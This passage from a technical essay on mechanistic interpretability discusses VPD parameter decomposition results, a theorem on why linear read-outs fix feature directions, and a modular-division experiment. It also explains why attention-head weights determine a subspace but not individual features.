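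VPD decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, using about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents in total and an average of 205 at each position. One subcomponent was active mainly on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. In the attention modules, the query and key subcomponents usually extended over several heads, so the parts of the computation didn't correspond to individual heads. When the model had to close an angle bracket, removing two MLP subcomponents reduced the probability of the correct symbol from 0.547 to 0.046.

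The number of subcomponents in use also hardly depended on how many were available. As Bushnaq and colleagues increased the total eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. Transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a wide, sparse layer, used more of their features as the dictionary grew. The subcomponents' stability is an advantage over methods in which dictionary size largely determines how finely features are divided.

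The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its training. Adversarial multipliers did more damage, and the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be undesirable, since an adversary can exploit random interference in unused parts of the network, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

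They also say that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions about representations than other methods. Every combination of subcomponents is a possible set of weights for the original architecture, so the activation functions still act on the original neurons. VPD can find directions that aren't aligned with neurons while taking into account that the network computes in the neuron basis.

However, VPD assumes that the parts are simple, which it measures by rank and by how often they matter. Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to think these are the best measures. They saw signs that some subcomponents performed two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the read direction was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. VPD therefore also relies on a criterion to choose directions, although its criterion concerns the network's behaviour instead of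 the statistics of one layer. It also doesn't yet explain how subcomponents combine at the MLP's activation functions, where the neuron axes affect the computation.

### Linear read-outs

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture itself forces certain features into fixed subspaces. Their argument concerns features that the model reads from the residual stream through a linear map, such as the unembedding or the part of an attention head that determines what it copies:

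1. A linear read-out of a feature has the form w·h, where h is the stream vector and w depends only on the model's weights.
2. Any change to h that is perpendicular to w leaves the read-out unchanged.
3. Everything the read-out can detect therefore lies along w, which is the same in every context.

The theorem explains why "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" have to share a direction if the same linear read-out detects the country in both. It doesn't refer to the neuron axes, and rotating the stream rotates w with it. But the theorem assumes that a linear map can read the feature, which is most of what it is meant to explain. Whether a given feature meets this condition is an empirical question.

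To test the role of the read-out, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs, the numbers formed circles and the linear probe also succeeded. A network with a nonlinear read-out can therefore solve the task without the linear structure. The experiment doesn't show that a linear output layer would force the numbers into a circle, because that layer only requires the correct answers to be linearly readable at the end.

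The theorem also gives no reason to prefer either of the two animal dictionaries, because it applies equally to a circuit that reads hippos and one that reads size. It even applies to an equal mixture of a car and a cat, since some linear map reads that direction too. To find out which directions matter, we have to examine the maps the network contains.

Even these maps don't always single out directions. An attention head reads the stream with a matrix V and writes its result with a matrix O. As with queries and keys, replacing V with AV and O with OA⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible matrix A. This changes the individual rows of V but preserves the subspace they span, and the head reads nothing outside that subspace. Finding it requires only the weights, not a labelled variable, a sparsity penalty or a sample of activations. But a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions is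 likely to carry many features, and the head's weights alone don't determine how to divide it.
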